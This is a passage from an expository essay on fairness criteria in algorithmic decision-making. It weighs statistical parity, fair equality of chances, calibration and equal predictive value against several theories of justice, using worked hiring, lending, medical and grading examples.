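The final rule requires parity exactly when the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

This rule is plausible, but it doesn't depend on how much of a gap the injustice explains. If two points of a 30-point gap come from a biased test and the rest from differences that nobody considers unjust, the rule still requires equal rates. Yeom and Tschantz's criterion handles that case better.

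### One hiring gap under three theories of justice

To apply the rule, an employer must know which differences are unjust, and theories of justice differ on this. Suppose an employer hires every applicant who seems able to sell, 60 of 100 from group a and 30 of 100 from group b. The table shows whether the gap is unjust under each of three theories, depending on its cause.

| Why fewer people in group b seem able to sell | Desert by contribution | Luck egalitarianism | Rawls |
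|---|---|---|---|
| The interview underrates them | Unjust | Unjust | Unjust |
| Their families could not support them through unpaid internships | Just | Unjust | Unjust |
| Fewer of them were born outgoing | Just | Unjust | Just, under conditions |
| More of them freely chose to train for other work | Just | Just | Just, under conditions |

If people deserve jobs for what they contribute, the better salesperson deserves the job however she learned to sell. Hertweck and colleagues note that merit is therefore a reason to object to measurement bias but not to life's bias.

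*Luck egalitarianism* holds that inequalities are unjust when the people affected are not responsible for them. Nobody chooses their parents' income or their own temperament, so the second and third gaps are unjust. The fourth is just if the choices were really free. But Hertweck and colleagues doubt that two groups with equal potential would make such different choices unless something beyond their members' control influenced them, such as an expectation that employers will reject them.

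Rawls accepted inequalities that come from natural talent and motivation, as long as the social class people are born into does not influence them and institutions give the least advantaged members of society the best possible prospects. The internship gap fails the first condition because social class at birth influences it.

None of these judgments is by itself a reason for this employer to hire at equal rates. Rawls's theory and the version of luck egalitarianism that Hertweck and colleagues discuss are about institutions, including schools and governments. Someone could agree that the internship gap is unjust but conclude that the state should pay interns and the employer should keep hiring people who can do the job. The argument for changing the employer's decisions is stronger if the employer helped cause the gap, for instance by offering the unpaid internships itself.

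### Two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues go on to argue that their own rule is wrong in both directions.

Their first counterexample involves a severe congenital disorder. Everyone starts with the same risk of it, but discrimination has kept one group, the greens, in poverty. Green mothers are therefore more likely to live near chemical factories, where pollution raises the risk to their children. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test shows with perfect accuracy who will need it.

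Suppose 20 of every 1,000 green children and five of every 1,000 orange children would develop the disorder. Doctors who treat exactly these children would treat green children four times as often as orange children. The groups have equal potential and life's bias is unjust, so the rule requires equal rates. But if the doctors treated ten children per 1,000 in each group, ten green children would go without a treatment they needed, and five orange children would get migraines from a treatment they didn't need. Equal potential and unjust life's bias are therefore not always enough to require equal rates.

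Every child does best under the accurate policy, so nobody has even a weak claim against it, and the argument does not depend on adding up benefits across people. This makes the counterexample hard to dispute, but it also limits what it shows about jobs and loans. When there are more suitable applicants than jobs, someone who loses out under an accurate policy would have preferred a different policy.

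In the second counterexample, a flood strands people in a city and its suburbs, and a program decides where to send rescue drones. Most oranges live in the city and most greens in the suburbs, only because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. A program that maximises the number of lives saved sends most drones to the crowded city, so oranges are perhaps ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone needs rescue equally, and that nobody should have a worse chance of survival because they live in a suburb. If so, parity can be morally required even without measurement bias or injustice, and the other half of the rule fails too.

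They admit that this example is less robust than the first. To see why, suppose 1,000 people are stranded in each place and there are enough drones for 100 flights. A flight saves four people in the city or one in the suburbs.

| Flights to the city | Flights to the suburbs | Saved in the city | Saved in the suburbs | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
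| 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Equal chances of rescue would mean 240 more deaths. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number saved, which seems right. The example supports treating equal rates as one moral reason among others, but not as an overriding requirement.

### Equal prospects for people with equal claims

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose a principle that explains both counterexamples. They write "desert*", with an asterisk, for whatever justifies giving some people more than others in a particular case. It may be desert in the ordinary sense, but it may also be need or responsibility. Let J be how much of it a person has, and U the benefit or harm that the person receives. *Fair equality of chances* requires that people with the same J have the same prospects, whatever their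 group:

P(U = u | J = j, A = a) = P(U = u | J = j) for every u, j and a

Everyone in the flood has the same need, so everyone should have the same chance of rescue. The children in the clinic have different needs. The accurate policy treats exactly the children who need treatment, so it gives greens and oranges with the same need the same prospects, even though it treats greens more often.

Several familiar conditions are special cases:

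| What justifies inequality (J) | What counts as the benefit (U) | Resulting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that differs among these people | The decision | Statistical parity |
| The legitimate factors, L | The decision | Conditional statistical parity |
| The outcome, Y | The decision | Equalized odds |

Conditional statistical parity therefore follows from the principle under two assumptions. The first is that the factors held constant justify unequal treatment, which a tainted factor does not. The second is that the decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it. Suppose a bank lends to 70% of the people with clean records in each group, but charges group b so much interest that only half of its borrowers end up better off, while all borrowers in the other group do. People with clean records are equally likely to get a loan in either group, but their chance of benefiting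 is 35% in group b and 70% in the other group.

The principle also shows what people disagree about in the hiring case. Someone who thinks contribution justifies inequality will hold present selling ability constant, and may find no unfairness in the internship gap. A luck egalitarian will hold constant only what applicants are responsible for. If the two groups made equally good use of the chances they had, this standard again calls for equal hiring rates. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) turns the principle into a step-by-step procedure that begins with a moral assessment of the case and uses it to select a statistical criterion.

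The procedure can't supply the moral assessment, and Loi and colleagues don't claim that it can. They also concede that real data may never contain a label that matches what justifies inequality. Their principle doesn't condemn every injustice. Cedar Bank refused everyone, for example, and still satisfies the principle. Loi and colleagues accept this because they want to separate mistakes that are merely unjust from those that are also unfair, in that they tend to fall more heavily on one socially important group.

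### Parity and its critics

Many computer scientists reject parity because it permits careless selection in one group and rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) traces both objections to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. Carey and Wu add that parity lets a decision maker trade wrongful refusals for wrongful approvals, as if the two did equal harm.

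Räz finds these objections weak and argues that parity has a distinctive role in thinking about fairness. The first objection shows only that parity is not sufficient, and a bank can combine it with other checks. The second assumes that the outcome is the right basis for the decision. Equalized odds and equal predictive value, which requires predictions to be right equally often in each group, rest on the same assumption. Both permit any gap that a perfect predictor would produce, even if the gap comes entirely from past injustice. Parity is distinctive partly because it does not permit such gaps.

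Ramnarayan argues that parity may come closer to fairness than decisions based on base rates when past mistreatment explains why those rates differ. But Ramnarayan would rather find out why the rates differ and account for the harm in other measures, because parity alone can still lead to arbitrary choices between individuals. This is good advice when the cause is known and its effects can be measured. Otherwise, parity has the advantage of not requiring anyone to estimate those effects.

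The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more radical criticism in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considers 11 statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires at most one of them, *calibration within groups*. A score is calibrated within groups if, for instance, in every group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Hedden describes a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates.

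The predictor described earlier reads the labels on people's coins, after chance has assigned both the coins and the rooms. It violates the other ten criteria at once, including parity, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. If the predictor is perfectly fair, violating these criteria cannot be unfair in itself, even slightly, though it may still be evidence of unfairness.

Loi and colleagues reply that the rooms are not socially important groups. One fair case refutes the claim that parity is necessary for every pair of groups, but not the claim that it is necessary for races or sexes. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has been a basis of oppression and affects how people behave and what features they have. Still, anyone who makes the narrower claim has to explain why an otherwise harmless difference becomes unfair when the groups are socially important.

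Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, suggests one possible explanation, though not in defence of parity. A woman rejected by the only employer biased against women can easily find work elsewhere, but if nearly all employers are biased, the rejections add up and shape her life. Similarly, a person in the less fortunate room loses once, whereas a member of a disadvantaged race may meet the same gap at every bank and employer. This explains why such gaps deserve more attention, but it doesn't show that they are all unfair.

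Hedden's argument also applies only to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them. Hedden accepts that a fair prediction can lead to unfair decisions, and that the unfairness may lie in society rather than in the algorithm. The remedy might then be reparations, criminal justice reform or different risk thresholds for different groups. A court could therefore accept Hedden's whole argument and still choose thresholds that equalise detention rates.

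### Fair predictions and fair allocation

The philosopher Fabian Beigang bases a theory on this division between prediction and allocation. In his theory, a prediction is unfair if it is systematically wrong about some group, and an allocation is unfair if it distributes something valuable unjustly. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, similarly distinguish the prediction from the decision based on it, and argue that fairness takes more than a fair prediction model.

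On this view, parity is a possible rule for allocation but a poor one for prediction. One method in the last section gave the same score, 0.65, to applicants with an 85% chance of repaying and applicants with a 45% chance. A bank that follows Beigang's distinction would keep the two estimates separate and decide openly whether to lend to some applicants with lower scores. It could then see how much risk it was taking for the sake of equality, and would still have accurate estimates for other purposes.

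Prediction and allocation are not always easy to separate, because somebody first has to choose what to predict. A model may predict arrests without systematic error and still mislead a court that cares about crime. A prediction can also do harm before anyone allocates anything. Hedden mentions the black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think a belief like hers, that he worked there, is itself morally wrong, even when it rests on accurate statistics about who works at the club. Beigang's division can accommodate such wrongs only if a prediction can be unfair without being systematically mistaken.

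A related dispute is whether bias against one group can also be unfair to another group that overlaps with it. Loi and colleagues report an example of Beigang's in which an algorithm wrongly flags members of one ethnic group more often, but only because it is biased against young people and that group has more of them. Beigang thinks such an algorithm can be fair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues disagree, and they have the better argument, because age cannot justify the ethnic gap if the bias against young people is unjustified.

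### Equal predictive value and fair shares

Hinsch also separates procedure from distribution, but sets only one statistical condition for a non-discriminatory procedure, which is that the model must have equal *predictive value* in every group. In each group, the same share of the people a bank predicts will default should actually default, and the same share of those it predicts will repay should actually repay.

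The main argument for this test is that decision makers know their predictions but not the outcomes. Hinsch imagines an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger cares how often security staff wrongly stop innocent people. The staff do not know that he is innocent, so they must ask how likely someone who triggers the alarm is to be dangerous. Hinsch argues that there can be no general duty to act on what other people know about themselves. Hinsch also rejects fairness to groups as a separate idea, because it would be puzzling if a group were treated unfairly when none of its members were.

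But equal predictive value permits very unequal treatment. Loi and colleagues give an example, adapted from another philosopher, in which a teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 102 of 303 | 201 of 303 |
| Papers that receive an A | 3 of 303 | 300 of 303 |
| A grades that are correct | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
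| B grades that are correct | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |
| Deserving papers that receive an A | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |

Each grade is correct two-thirds of the time in both groups, so the teacher passes Hinsch's test. Yet the gap between the groups is 33 percentage points in what the papers deserve and 98 points in the grades. Yeom and Tschantz prove that equal predictive value puts no limit on how much a model can amplify a disparity.

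Hinsch can reply that a fair procedure must also keep errors reasonably low and use all the available evidence. A teacher who can read the papers should get fewer than a third of the grades wrong. This reply works for the teacher, but not for a lender that has no better evidence. If such a lender refuses nearly all the good borrowers in one group and accepts nearly all of them in another, Hinsch would have to treat the difference as a matter of distributive justice. But the good borrowers it refused might reasonably say the procedure was unfair to them.

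Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, argue that the two kinds of parity are complementary. Using a causal analysis, they place them on a spectrum that depends on what counts as a business necessity. The more of the causes behind a gap an employer may properly rely on, the further the right test moves from equal rates toward equal predictive value. In the hiring case, the dispute would then be about whether the employer may rely on selling skills that only some applicants could afford to acquire.

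Although Hinsch rejects fairness to groups, the distributive part of Hinsch's theory can still support changing who gets selected. It requires that burdens on individuals, including the worst off, be proportionate. A poor credit rating for frequent house moves may be a nuisance to a well-paid professional but a disaster for someone on a low income. Hinsch also argues for proportional representation among groups such as senior managers and political leaders, because their decisions affect everyone and their judgement reflects interests that tend to differ between demographic groups.

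Proportional representation can conflict with statistical parity, which requires equal hiring rates. Suppose half of a country's workers are women, but 300 women and 700 men apply for 100 senior management jobs. Equal hiring rates would give 30 of the jobs to women. Proportional representation would give them 50, so the company would have to hire about 17% of the women who applied and 7% of the men. For a job with no power over other people, such as stacking shelves, the argument from representation gives no reason to adjust the rates.
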